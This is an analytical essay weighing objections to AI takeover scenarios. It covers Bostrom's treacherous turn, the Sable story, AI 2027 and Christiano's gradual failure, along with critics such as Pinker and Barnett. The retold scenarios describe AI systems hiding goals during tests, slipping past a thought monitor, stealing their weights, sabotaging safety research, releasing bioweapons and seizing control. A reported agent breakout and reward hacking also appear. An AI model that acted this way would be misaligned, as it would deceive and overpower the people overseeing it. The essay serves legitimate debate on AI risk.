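# Are AI takeover stories unfalsifiable, anthropomorphic or science fiction? The objections, the replies and the evidence

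## The takeover stories and the three objections to them

An AI takeover is an event or process in which AI systems gain decisive control over humanity's future against human wishes, either suddenly or gradually. None has happened, so people who warn of one argue from theory and from the behaviour of present systems, and very often they tell a story. A *takeover scenario* is a step-by-step account of how a takeover might happen, meant as either a forecast or an illustration of one possible path. In most scenarios, a company builds a *superintelligence*, an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. The system is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. It hides this while humans can still switch it off, and acts on it once they no longer can.

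Critics say that nobody can test AI takeover stories, that the stories read human motives into machines, and that they assume machines will have near-unlimited competence, an idea that comes more from science fiction than from engineering. How much each objection weakens a story depends on the story and its author's purpose.

### Four stories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the modern plot its standard form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Programmers build an AI that at first depends on them for its improvement. It then becomes better at designing AI than they are and improves itself far beyond them. Bostrom calls the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the *takeoff*, and worries most about a fast one. The AI appears cooperative while it prepares in secret, and turns on humans openly only when it is strong enough to win, perhaps with weapons that no human has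 thought of. Bostrom calls this the *treacherous turn*. The plot depends on two general claims. The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival, so even the paperclip-maker would have a reason to resist shutdown.

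Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tell the story of an AI called Sable in three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, retold it at length in a 2025 review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Sable grows smarter the more chips it runs on, and its makers set it to work on hard mathematical problems using all their chips at once. They have forbidden it to think about improving itself, and a smaller AI watches for such thoughts, but Sable's reasoning drifts into an idiom that lets it think them anyway. It then passes on its wish to escape to the weaker version that the company releases to the public. Copies of that version find one another, steal Sable's weights (the numbers that make up the model), hack cryptocurrency and rent computers for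 an unmonitored Sable. Sable still needs people to keep the data centres running, so instead of killing everyone at this stage, it releases a virus that feels like a light cold and a month later gives its victims, on average, twelve kinds of cancer. Humanity hands over enormous computing power in the search for cures, and Sable uses it to work out how to make itself a superintelligence that keeps its goals. Once it no longer needs people, it kills them directly, or they die as a side effect of its industry.

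*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is the most detailed of the four stories and is told month by month. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. Alexander, the reviewer of Sable, is a co-author and rewrote the text in a livelier style. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AIs to speed up AI research, and by September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of a model, Agent-4, at about fifty times human thinking speed. Agent-4's training rewarded success at tasks, but could reward honesty only where someone could check the answer. The model ends up with drives towards research progress and influence and almost no concern for human preferences. It recognises tests and behaves well in them. (Researchers who study real models use the term *evaluation awareness* when a model recognises, or acts as if it recognises, that it is being tested.) An older model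 and crude probes of Agent-4's internal activity turn up circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research, and a whistleblower leaks the evidence. With a Chinese competitor two months behind, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to carry on.

That vote opens the "race" ending; *AI 2027* also has a "slowdown" ending in which humans stay in control. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to officials through good advice and ordinary lobbying; the scenario explicitly does not assume that it can talk any human into anything. In 2028 it directs a military and industrial build-up in special economic zones, while a Chinese AI urges Beijing to do the same. By the end of the year, the zones' factories produce a million robots a month. A peace deal in 2029 replaces both systems with a joint one,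 Consensus-1, which secretly serves the two AIs' goals. By mid-2030 people are in the way of further factories and solar panels. Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. The same group, the AI Futures Project, has since written a variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two rivals trail OpenBrain by only a month.

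Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, wrote against all such plots in *What failure looks like* (2019). He said failure would probably not match the "stereotyped image" of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. His own story has two parts. In the first, machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure, and they lose what they cannot measure. A police force, for example, might reduce reported crimes without reducing crime. In the second, training favours patterns of behaviour that extend their own influence, much as competitive markets and ecosystems do, and these patterns come to dominate a system until it suddenly breaks down. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he said the point of no return comes when humans have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI employees. They cannot take it back, because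 almost everybody who does anything in that world is an AI that does not want them to. This is still a takeover, since people lose control, but the story requires no secret plan and specifies no date.

### What the stories are for

An author can use a scenario to forecast, illustrate or persuade, and each use has to meet a different standard.

*AI 2027* is openly a forecast. It presents its authors' best guess and names "predictive accuracy" as the goal, while granting that it depicts "one of many possible futures". When it was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with the general abilities of a human), though their median estimates were somewhat later. They regard the part up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest. They thought AI's progress during 2027, from doing most of a research engineer's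 job to surpassing all humans at everything, might plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. Unlike a parable, a forecast can lose credibility if events contradict it, and the authors say they wanted to make concrete predictions so that people could judge years later who was right.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a misaligned superintelligence would win somehow, and they use the story of Sable to help readers who cannot imagine how a program on a server could hurt anyone. Alexander reports that they present it only as an example, with the caveat that nobody can know how events would really go. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), a review of the book for Lawfare, the journalist Jakub Kraus finds them certain of the outcome but notes that they spend little effort on when such a system might arrive.

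The third use is persuasion. The book ends by calling for a treaty to ban further AI progress, and Alexander half-jokingly considers it "a ritual object used to power a media blitz". *AI 2027* says that it "is not a recommendation or exhortation", but its team accepted a popular blogger's offer to rewrite the forecast in an engaging style, so they plainly wanted readers as well as accuracy.

An objection can defeat one of these uses without affecting the others. If 2028 arrived without anything like Agent-4, *AI 2027* would lose some credit as a forecast, though only some, given its stated range of dates. The Sable story has no date, so it would lose none. Alexander complains that the trick by which more chips make Sable suddenly smarter is an "extra unjustified assumption", one that happens to produce exactly the abrupt jump that Yudkowsky and Soares expect and more moderate worriers don't.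 This would be a serious objection to a forecast, because every added assumption makes the whole less likely. It is a serious objection to an illustration only if no slower route leads to the same outcome, and *AI 2027* is in effect an attempt to build a slower route. Kraus's criticisms work the same way. He finds it implausible that Sable's makers would run no real safety tests, that intelligence agencies would blame human hackers for every one of its attacks, and that nobody would suspect an AI during a plague lasting years. He is right about the plot, but whether this weakens the thesis depends on whether the story could still reach its ending with a more alert humanity.

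A vivid story may leave a reader much more convinced of its conclusion without giving them any new facts. That would be a good reason to distrust the reader's added confidence, but not a reason to think the conclusion is false.

Critics can fairly complain about how these uses mix. An author who publishes a timetable and, after it fails, says it was only an illustration has changed the standard for judging it. *AI 2027* made this harder to do by stating its purpose in advance, while the Sable chapters leave more room for it. Critics make a corresponding mistake when they refute one twist in the Sable story, such as the virus, and assume they have refuted the general thesis.

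### The objections and who presses them

A claim is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would count against it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work at the AI company Mechanize, argue that the theory behind the Sable story fails this test because it makes no predictions about the AI systems that come before superintelligence and explains data only after the fact. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made the same complaint in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he asked what the testable hypothesis was and what would falsify it. The dispute is partly about *auxiliary assumptions*, the side assumptions that a theory's defenders can change to protect it from a failed prediction. For example, defenders could assume that the AI behaves well only because it is still weak, and then good behaviour would no longer count against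 the theory. The objection applies most strongly to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It applies much less to *AI 2027*, at least for the years covered by that story's many dates and quantities.

The second objection is *anthropomorphism*, which means ascribing human motives or mental states to something without sufficient grounds. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes it against the doom scenarios in general. The Chinese technology site ITHome (2026), in *哈佛大学心理学家*, summarises his view as that they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. In a 2019 article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued much the same. They wrote that evolution gave humans and other social animals their urge for dominance, and that nothing comparable has shaped machines. Scenario authors answer that they mean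 something weaker by "wanting". When Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chess engine wants to win, they mean that it defends its pieces and lays traps as if it did. In this sense a *goal-directed agent* is any system whose behaviour is best predicted by assuming that it selects actions to bring about some outcome. *AI 2027* prefaces its account of what Agent-4 "likes" with the words "At the risk of anthropomorphizing". Barnett and colleagues, of Mechanize, make the opposite objection, so a reply that satisfies Pinker may not satisfy them. They think that Yudkowsky and Soares make AI too alien, and that the misbehaviour of real models, such as cheating and flattery, looks thoroughly human.

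The third objection is about competence and usually comes with a remark about fiction. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* quotes a passage in which Pinker faults the scenarios for treating intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals through humans up to "perfect omniscience". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, doubts the forecasters' own competence. According to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he holds that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields from which they expect it to come. He doesn't dismiss the warnings, though, and disagrees mainly about timing.

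The AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan makes the science fiction objection in an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*. He likens extinction by AI to aliens landing tomorrow and calls it "a made-up risk" that people take seriously mainly because of films and the entertainment industry. In a 2026 essay for the magazine Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball traces takeover stories from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) through Karel Čapek's play *RUR* (1920), whose factory-made workers wipe out humanity, to the Terminator films. He argues that AI companies exploit this history. A claim's origins in fiction can explain why people find it easy to believe, but they don't show that it is false. Jules Verne wrote a novel about a journey to the Moon before anyone landed there. Fiction may also explain some of the behaviour of language models, which learn from text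 that includes the same novels and film scripts. According to the *role-play explanation*, a model misbehaves in a test because the prompt resembles a story in which an AI would misbehave.

### Interests, and the public quarrel of 2026

Several of the disputants have something to gain. Mechanize's business is automating work with AI, and its founders open their essay by remarking that critics say their work will destroy the world. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. On the other side, MIRI exists to press for the ban that the Sable story supports, under which inspectors would monitor large collections of AI chips and states could, as a last resort, bomb data centres. *AI 2027* promised policy recommendations and says outright that the "slowdown" choice in its story is better than the "race" choice. Alexander, whom this account of Sable relies on, helped write a competing scenario and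 has handed out grants in AI safety. The critic Paris Marx argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that such talk makes money for AI companies. That might explain an executive's warning, but it does not fit Yudkowsky and Soares, whose treaty would end the companies' main business.

The dispute reached the general public in September 2026. Over the summer, according to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a training environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic and had also worked at OpenAI, wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". A colleague, Evan Hubinger, supported him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent.

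On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Six days later, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker declined because he considered such debates a spectator sport, and repeated that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander replied by the end of the month. Pinker published a long rejoinder, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), on 23 November. He opens by quoting the extermination scene from *AI 2027*, then points out that 2027, its authors' most likely year, was about six weeks away, though he mentions that their medians were later. But 2027 was their estimate for the arrival of AGI, and the killing in the story comes in 2030.

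## Can a prediction of AI takeover be tested?

The charge that takeover stories are unfalsifiable draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who proposed in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a scientific theory must forbid something. "All swans are white" forbids black swans, so a single black swan refutes it, while no number of white ones can prove it. A theory that fits whatever happens forbids nothing, so Popper considered it unscientific, though not necessarily false or useless. Atomism was speculation for some two thousand years before physicists found ways to test it. A takeover could therefore still happen even if the story predicting it is unfalsifiable, but nobody could count events as confirming that story, since no event could have gone against it.

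### Existence claims, conditionals and extinction

The most basic takeover claim is that some path exists by which an AI could take control. No finite set of observations can refute it. If biologists proved that the cancer-causing virus in the Sable story could not work, a defender could propose another path. Popper saw that every pure existence claim has this property. For example, no number of black ravens can refute the claim that white ravens exist, because there may always be a white one somewhere else. Sceptics who say that no AI will ever take over are making a claim that a single takeover would refute, though no number of years without one could prove it. Their claim is better by Popper's criterion, but only because of its logical form. When the question is whether a safe way to build superintelligence exists, the optimists are the ones making a claim that cannot be refuted.

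Authors can make an existence claim testable by adding limits such as a date, a quantity or a mechanism. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in September 2027, which is specific enough to rule out many other outcomes. Adding a probability helps less. Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI has more than a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade is compatible with both extinction and survival. Popper accepted that probability statements can't be strictly refuted, and suggested that scientists agree to treat a result as refuting a statement if the statement makes that result very improbable. This method suits events that can be repeated, such as dice throws, rather than a single event such as human extinction.

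The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional, which raises a different problem. Nobody can observe whether the second half follows from the first until someone builds a superintelligence. But an untested conditional is as credible as the tested theory behind it. An engineer may say that a bridge will collapse under a thousand tonnes without ever loading it, and people believe her because her statement follows from a theory of steel that others have tested on thousands of smaller pieces.

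A prediction that humanity will be extinct by a certain date can be proved wrong when the date passes, but if it came true, nobody would be left to record it. Anyone who checks will find that humanity has survived so far, whether the danger was large or small. But this difficulty applies only to the final step of the story, and only in versions that end in extinction. In Christiano's world of 100 billion AI employees, people are still alive and could notice that they had lost control. In *AI 2027*, factories turn out a million robots a month more than a year before anybody dies, so people would have plenty of evidence to check before then.

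### Lakatos's test

Popper's criterion is too strict as a description of good science, since scientists often keep a theory after a failed prediction and turn out to be right. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, calculated where it must be, and found Neptune there in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the theory's prediction, so astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity.

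The Hungarian philosopher Imre Lakatos built his account of science, published in 1970, around such cases. He argued that scientists protect a *hard core* of central claims with a belt of auxiliary assumptions, and change those assumptions when a prediction fails. He called a research programme *progressive* if its revisions predict new facts and some of those predictions prove correct, as with Neptune, and *degenerating* if its defenders only adjust assumptions afterwards to fit known facts.

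Lakatos's test suits the takeover dispute much better than Popper's. The hard core of Yudkowsky and Soares's position is that training by anything like present methods will give a superintelligence goals its makers did not intend, and that it will then defeat them. The date, the design of the system and its behaviour while still weak all belong to the protective belt. One hostile blog post, *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, makes the Lakatosian complaint bluntly: however wrong the forecasters are, "they just move the timeline and insist that they’re still correct". Its example is *AI 2027*, whose forecasters have said that they now expect somewhat later dates than when they published it. That is weak evidence of degeneration, because forecasters who never moved a date would be ignoring evidence. The complaint would be a good one if the date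 were the programme's only testable prediction.

It is harder to tell whether the programme has predicted anything new. Its admirers sometimes credit MIRI with foreseeing *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay disputes the credit with examples from older research. In a 1998 paper on teaching a simulated bicycle to ride to a target, the researchers rewarded progress towards the target but forgot to penalise riding away from it, and the bicycle circled its starting point. In a 2004 paper, a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track learned to shuttle back and forth along one straight stretch. The commenter is right that MIRI did not discover the phenomenon. Defenders could still claim a smaller success if they could show where they predicted that the fault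 would persist in the most capable commercial systems, even though engineers had good reason to remove it.

### What Barnett and colleagues demand of the theory

Barnett and colleagues ask, in effect, for the tested theory of steel. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual unfriendly superintelligence as proof. But Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about deep learning, the method by which companies train today's large neural networks, and such a claim ought to have consequences for networks that already exist. If it has consequences only for future superintelligences, Barnett and colleagues call it "functionally unfalsifiable". They complain that the book's main chapter on misalignment spends about 800 words on a dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 on an invented company, Galvanic, and its AI, Mink, with next to no research on real models. (The book's online supplement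 does list six real cases of misbehaviour, which they consider human failings and not alien ones.)

Barnett and colleagues also point to everyday experience. Millions of people use AI systems daily, often in situations that the training data never covered, and developers keep giving the systems new tools, yet people rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their supplement that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of what is inside it, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly, and many different goals could produce the same manner. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning could be used to accuse anyone. A coworker might bring homemade cookies to the office out of generosity, as part of a plan to poison everyone, or for many other reasons, but they say the sinister explanation is implausible without specific evidence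 of a plot.

Barnett and colleagues say both that the theory makes no predictions about present systems and that it "would most naturally predict" AIs which people catch plotting. These claims seem to conflict, because if the second is true, the theory has made a prediction and done badly. Lakatos's terms remove the contradiction. The theory's hard core by itself suggests that misaligned AIs should misbehave now, but an auxiliary assumption, that they behave well while they are weak, cancels that implication. The objection is then that defenders added the assumption to save the theory. But Bostrom described this behavior, which he called the treacherous turn, in 2014, years before friendly chatbots gave defenders a reason to add it. Barnett and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated neither language models nor how easily developers would get them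 to behave in a friendly way.

Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI as an organisation do not seem to have answered the essay directly. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, by the MIRI researcher Max Harms, comes closest, but it replies to a different critic, a philosophy blogger who had found the book's case inconclusive. Harms separates the claim that everyone will die from the claim that readers should be more than 90 per cent sure of it. He says that the book argues for the first, and that if the evidence is inconclusive, "that’s a problem with your body of evidence, not the ideas themselves". He also thinks that a non-expert who finishes this one short book as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares has made a mistake.

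A shortage of evidence doesn't refute anything, as Harms rightly says, but it gives no reason for confidence either, and the authors are very confident. Harms traces their pessimism to years of looking for solutions without finding any. Readers cannot check that experience, and other researchers have had similar experience. A commenter on his post points out that many capable people know of no alignment method they trust and are still nowhere near 99 per cent confident, and says he has never found out what explains the difference.

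Yudkowsky's general answer to the demand for intermediate predictions is that the end of a process can be easier to predict than its course. His usual example is chess. An amateur playing Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, can predict that he will lose but can't predict the program's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as it does. Physics has many similar cases. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour.

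The examples are sound, and show that Barnett and colleagues cannot demand a prediction for every stage, but AI may not resemble them. Chess has two players, fixed rules and a loser for every winner, and we know from the record of thousands of games who wins. Applying the example to AI means assuming that the AIs act together as one player, that they are playing against humanity, and that they want the thing humans would have to lose, all of which are disputed. People who know an endpoint also usually know something about the approach to it. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next month. Similarly, a takeover theorist need not predict which company builds the first superintelligence, but should be able to say how the systems just short of it will differ from what an optimist expects.

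### Evolution and gradient descent

Yudkowsky and Soares support their central claim with an analogy to natural selection, which "trained" humans to leave descendants. Humans ended up liking ice cream, which nobody could have foreseen from that training target. Developers train an AI by *gradient descent*. They measure how far its output is from what they want, calculate how changing each of its internal numbers would reduce the error, adjust all the numbers slightly, and repeat this many times. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the resulting preferences to be just as hard to foresee.

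Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can alter only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing of what an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts the network itself. They compare evolution to someone who designs a training program and lets it train a network without oversight, so surprising results are to be expected. They consider gradient descent closer to learning within a lifetime, and argue that one can predict with high reliability that a child raised in a culture where everyone condemns lending money at interest will grow up to condemn it.

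A commenter under the Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay thinks that this exaggerates the developers' control. Developers can adjust every number in the network, but only through a scoring rule and a simple recipe for updating, both of which would easily fit into DNA. In principle they could use this access to specify an AI's motives very finely, but in practice, the commenter says, they pick scoring rules by feel and see what works. S.K., who went through the essay line by line on LessWrong, instead challenges the lending example, arguing that cultures that condemn sex outside marriage have never had much success in preventing it. Lending at interest is itself nearly as good a counterexample, since medieval merchants who shared the Church's condemnation of usury wrote ingenious contracts to disguise it.

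Barnett and colleagues weaken the analogy between evolution and training. Evolution works through a much narrower channel than training does, so the analogy can no longer show that training must produce unforeseeable goals. But their argument doesn't show that training will produce foreseeable ones. Adjusting every number in a network fixes what the network does on the training examples, but several different goals may fit those examples equally well and lead to different behaviour only when the system has options that it never had in training. Researchers can test this with today's models by changing a system's surroundings and widening its options. Trained behaviour should mostly carry over if training resembles upbringing, and should often depart from the target if training resembles evolution. On this point, the theory of Yudkowsky and Soares makes a prediction that could be shown wrong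 before any takeover.

### One try

Against people who trust in trial and error, the book argues that the decisive trial cannot be repeated. Until a certain point, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to prevent engineers from changing its goals, but after that point an attempt would succeed. Engineers can test their methods only before that point, and the methods must then work after it "on the first try".

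Barnett and colleagues deny that there is such a sharp line. They see a long continuum between a powerless agent and one that could easily conquer the world, and they place Microsoft in the middle because nobody could simply switch it off, but it could not wipe out humanity. They expect AIs to pass through this middle region too, able to resist control in some circumstances and not in others, and they expect people to see problems there and correct them. They compare this process to breeding cleverer humans by genetic engineering over many generations. The last generation might be able to defeat everyone else, but its makers would have had many earlier generations to learn from. Cars, aeroplanes and electricity became safe in this way, and they argue that language models have too. Between GPT-1 and GPT-5, OpenAI made its models far more controllable without a grand solution to alignment,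 by releasing them, observing faults and patching them.

Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated slow progress and compared it to raising unfriendly dragons, which will roast you once grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether raising them more slowly would make them safer. That is a fair reply, but it does not show that slower progress would make AI safer.

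The defenders' better reply is that "one try" refers to the first system that would succeed in taking over if it tried, not to a single experiment. Engineers may learn a great deal from thousands of earlier systems, but they could not fix this one after it had tried. Read this way, the claim is true almost by definition if such systems ever exist, but it is also much weaker. Most patients survive a surgeon's first operation on their heart because of what surgeons learned from earlier patients. The claim is frightening only if lessons from weaker systems will not carry over to the critical one, and the difference between the systems does not by itself show that.

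S.K. uses *AI 2027* to show how the premise could come true without a sudden leap. In that scenario, OpenBrain iterates from Agent-0 onwards. Agent-3 is already misaligned, but people don't notice because it no longer reasons in text they can read. The humans and Agent-3 find the evidence only when Agent-4 turns actively adversarial, and *AI 2027* expresses uncertainty about whether anyone would find it in reality. So the time that gradual improvement gives people helps only if they can see the fault. A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* argues for the optimists that if people could revise an AI's values at leisure, the complexity of human values would hardly matter. On this view, the whole difficulty comes from assuming that AIs will grow powerful very fast and without supervision, which pessimists often leave unstated.

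*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The models classified 82 per cent of the pairs as contradictory, but the two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about present facts. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible, describe current technology in much the same way and both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. The study covers only one podcast's guests, and for about three-quarters of the conclusions the models had to fill in at least one premise that the speaker had left unsaid.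 Still, its findings help explain why new facts about today's chatbots rarely change anyone's mind.

### The treacherous turn

The hardest case to test is an AI that plans to behave well until it is certain of winning, because the plan itself requires good behaviour. S.K. argues that current models could neither take over nor survive without humans, so they would gain nothing by trying, and the fact that they haven't tried is weak evidence of what they would do if they could. In the discussion of *Contra Hanson on AI risk*, a participant who has worked with a good deal of software doubts that commercial pressure would expose the problem either. Companies are more likely to catch bugs in the parts they monitor closely, such as payments, the participant says, though they miss some even there. The participant does not expect a misaligned superintelligence to reduce its maker's revenue before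 its takeover has succeeded.

Falsifiability is too crude a tool here, because it sorts observations into those that refute a theory and those that don't. In probability theory, an observation can make a theory more or less likely by degrees. A person can use Bayes' theorem to revise a *prior*, the probability that they gave a hypothesis before an observation. The revision depends on how likely the observation was if the hypothesis is true, compared with if it is false.

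Suppose that someone gives a 20 per cent probability to a model's being misaligned and hiding it. They watch it during a test. They think that a misaligned model would look friendly throughout the test 90 per cent of the time and let some concealment show the other 10 per cent. A well-aligned model would look friendly 99 per cent of the time, and 1 per cent of the time it would do something that looked like concealment. All of these numbers are invented. If the model looks friendly, the new probability of misalignment is

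0.20 × 0.90 / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.99) = 0.180 / 0.972 ≈ 18.5 per cent.

If the observer catches what looks like concealment, it is

0.20 × 0.10 / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 0.020 / 0.028 ≈ 71 per cent.

Friendliness lowers the suspicion slightly and concealment raises it a great deal. The observer expects friendliness about 97 times in 100, so the many small decreases balance the rare large increase, and the suspicion after the test is still 20 per cent on average. Anyone who becomes more worried when a model deceives its testers must therefore become at least a little less worried when it passes. Yudkowsky and Soares write that their six cases of misbehaviour look just like what their theory predicts. If so, the absence of such cases would have counted against the theory, which means that the theory was falsifiable and that they cannot treat all good behaviour as irrelevant.

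A friendly result is stronger evidence that a model is aligned when the test is better at catching misaligned models. The next table keeps the 20 per cent prior and the 1 per cent false alarm rate, and varies only the chance that a misaligned model appears friendly on the test.

| Chance that a misaligned model looks friendly | Probability of misalignment after friendly behaviour | Probability after apparent concealment |
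|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 18.5% | 71% |
| 50% | 11% | 93% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 96% |

The top row is the perfect treacherous turn, where both hypotheses predict the same behaviour, so watching the model provides no evidence for either. In the bottom row, friendly behaviour nearly rules out plotting. A search that finds nothing is evidence of absence only to the extent that it would have found something if it were there, and "we have never caught one plotting" may belong in either row. Repeating a weak test may not help much. Ten independent friendly results on a test that a plotting model passes 90 per cent of the time would lower a 20 per cent probability of plotting to about 9 per cent. But a model that knows how to hide from a test will probably hide from it all ten times, so millions of pleasant conversations may provide little more evidence than one.

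The right-hand column depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which is how often well-aligned models appear to conceal something. Much of the argument about misbehaviour in laboratories is about this rate. If it were 5 per cent of tests instead of 1, because the models were confused or acting out a familiar plot, observing apparent concealment would raise the suspicion in the second row only to 33 per cent.

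The same arithmetic explains why the cookie story seems so convincing. A poisoner and a generous colleague would both bring cookies, so the cookies are no evidence either way. If the chance that a coworker is a poisoner was one in a million before the cookies arrived, it is still one in a million afterwards. We eat them because we know that hardly any coworkers poison people. We have no comparable record for superintelligences, so people take their priors from theory, drawing on the orthogonality thesis, evolution or the history of safe technologies. Barnett and colleagues' cookie story therefore assumes the low prior that their remarks on gradient descent are supposed to justify. Yudkowsky and Soares must also justify their high estimate by theory, because if friendly behaviour is no evidence either way, it can't support that estimate.

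The prediction of a treacherous turn can also be tested to some extent, because perfect concealment takes skill and an AI would presumably pass through a stage at which it was inclined to deceive people but not yet good at it. Researchers can check whether a model behaves worse when it has reason to think it is unobserved, and they can examine its written reasoning and internal activity as well as its conduct. S.K. notes that *AI 2027* names one observation that would count against its own plot. If the first AIs to automate AI research still do most of their thinking in honest, readable English, it says, misalignment will be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

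### The same test for the sceptics

Barnett and colleagues' alternative is that developers will keep AI safe by observing problems and correcting them. A takeover would refute this claim, but too late for the refutation to be useful. A defender can count any lesser outcome as a success: if a model behaves well, iteration has worked; if it misbehaves and its developers fix the fault, iteration is working; and if the fault returns, they have not finished iterating. Answering every incident this way makes the claim as hard to refute as anything in the Sable story, and relies on the same kind of auxiliary assumption.

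Their best evidence, the growing controllability of GPT models, also does less than it seems to in distinguishing between two hypotheses. The first is that iteration will keep working at every level of capability, and the second is that it will work only until systems can evade it. Both predict that models will become steadily more obedient while they are still weak, so someone who gives the first hypothesis 80 per cent before looking at GPT-1 to GPT-5 should give it about 80 per cent afterwards. Cars and aeroplanes don't help distinguish the two either, because they have no goals that could lead them to hide defects from the people testing them.

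Sceptics can do better by saying in advance what they do not expect to see. One candidate is a fault that developers patch but that later returns in a form that is harder to detect. Suppose this has a 5 per cent chance of happening by some agreed date if iteration works at every level, and a 30 per cent chance if it works only for a while. A sceptic who was 80 per cent confident that iteration works at every level should drop to 40 per cent if it happened, and rise to about 84 per cent if people looked properly and did not find it. Barnett and colleagues nearly make such a commitment at the end of their essay. They write that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and reward hacking, so a serious harm with no such precedent would count against their view. But they don't say how close the precedent has to be, and an AI that seized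 a data centre to raise its test score could also be classed as reward hacking.

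## Must an advanced AI have goals of its own?

In most takeover stories, an AI takes control because control serves some goal of its own. Critics who call these stories anthropomorphic say that there is no reason to expect an AI to have such a goal, and that the stories portray a machine with the temperament of an ambitious human. If they are right, a machine could become extremely capable without becoming dangerous in the way the stories describe.

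### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

Pinker made the best-known version of this argument in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), from which he adapted the Popular Science article *We’re told to fear robots*. Jet planes fly better than eagles, he writes, but nobody worries that they will swoop down and seize our cattle. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, which is different from wanting any particular goal. In his account, humans have both intelligence and a drive to beat rivals and amass resources because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. Engineers don't need to build that drive into a machine, and Pinker says the machine could just as easily resemble the shmoos, creatures in the comic strip *Li'l Abner* that barbecue themselves for people to eat. The introduction to his essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power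 of Ideas* quotes him as saying that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

LeCun and Zador added evidence from zoology in their Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, and female orangutans, which live mostly alone, do not seek dominance either. Males of both species, however, fight over mates. LeCun and Zador conclude that intelligence does not produce the urge to dominate, which has more to do with testosterone.

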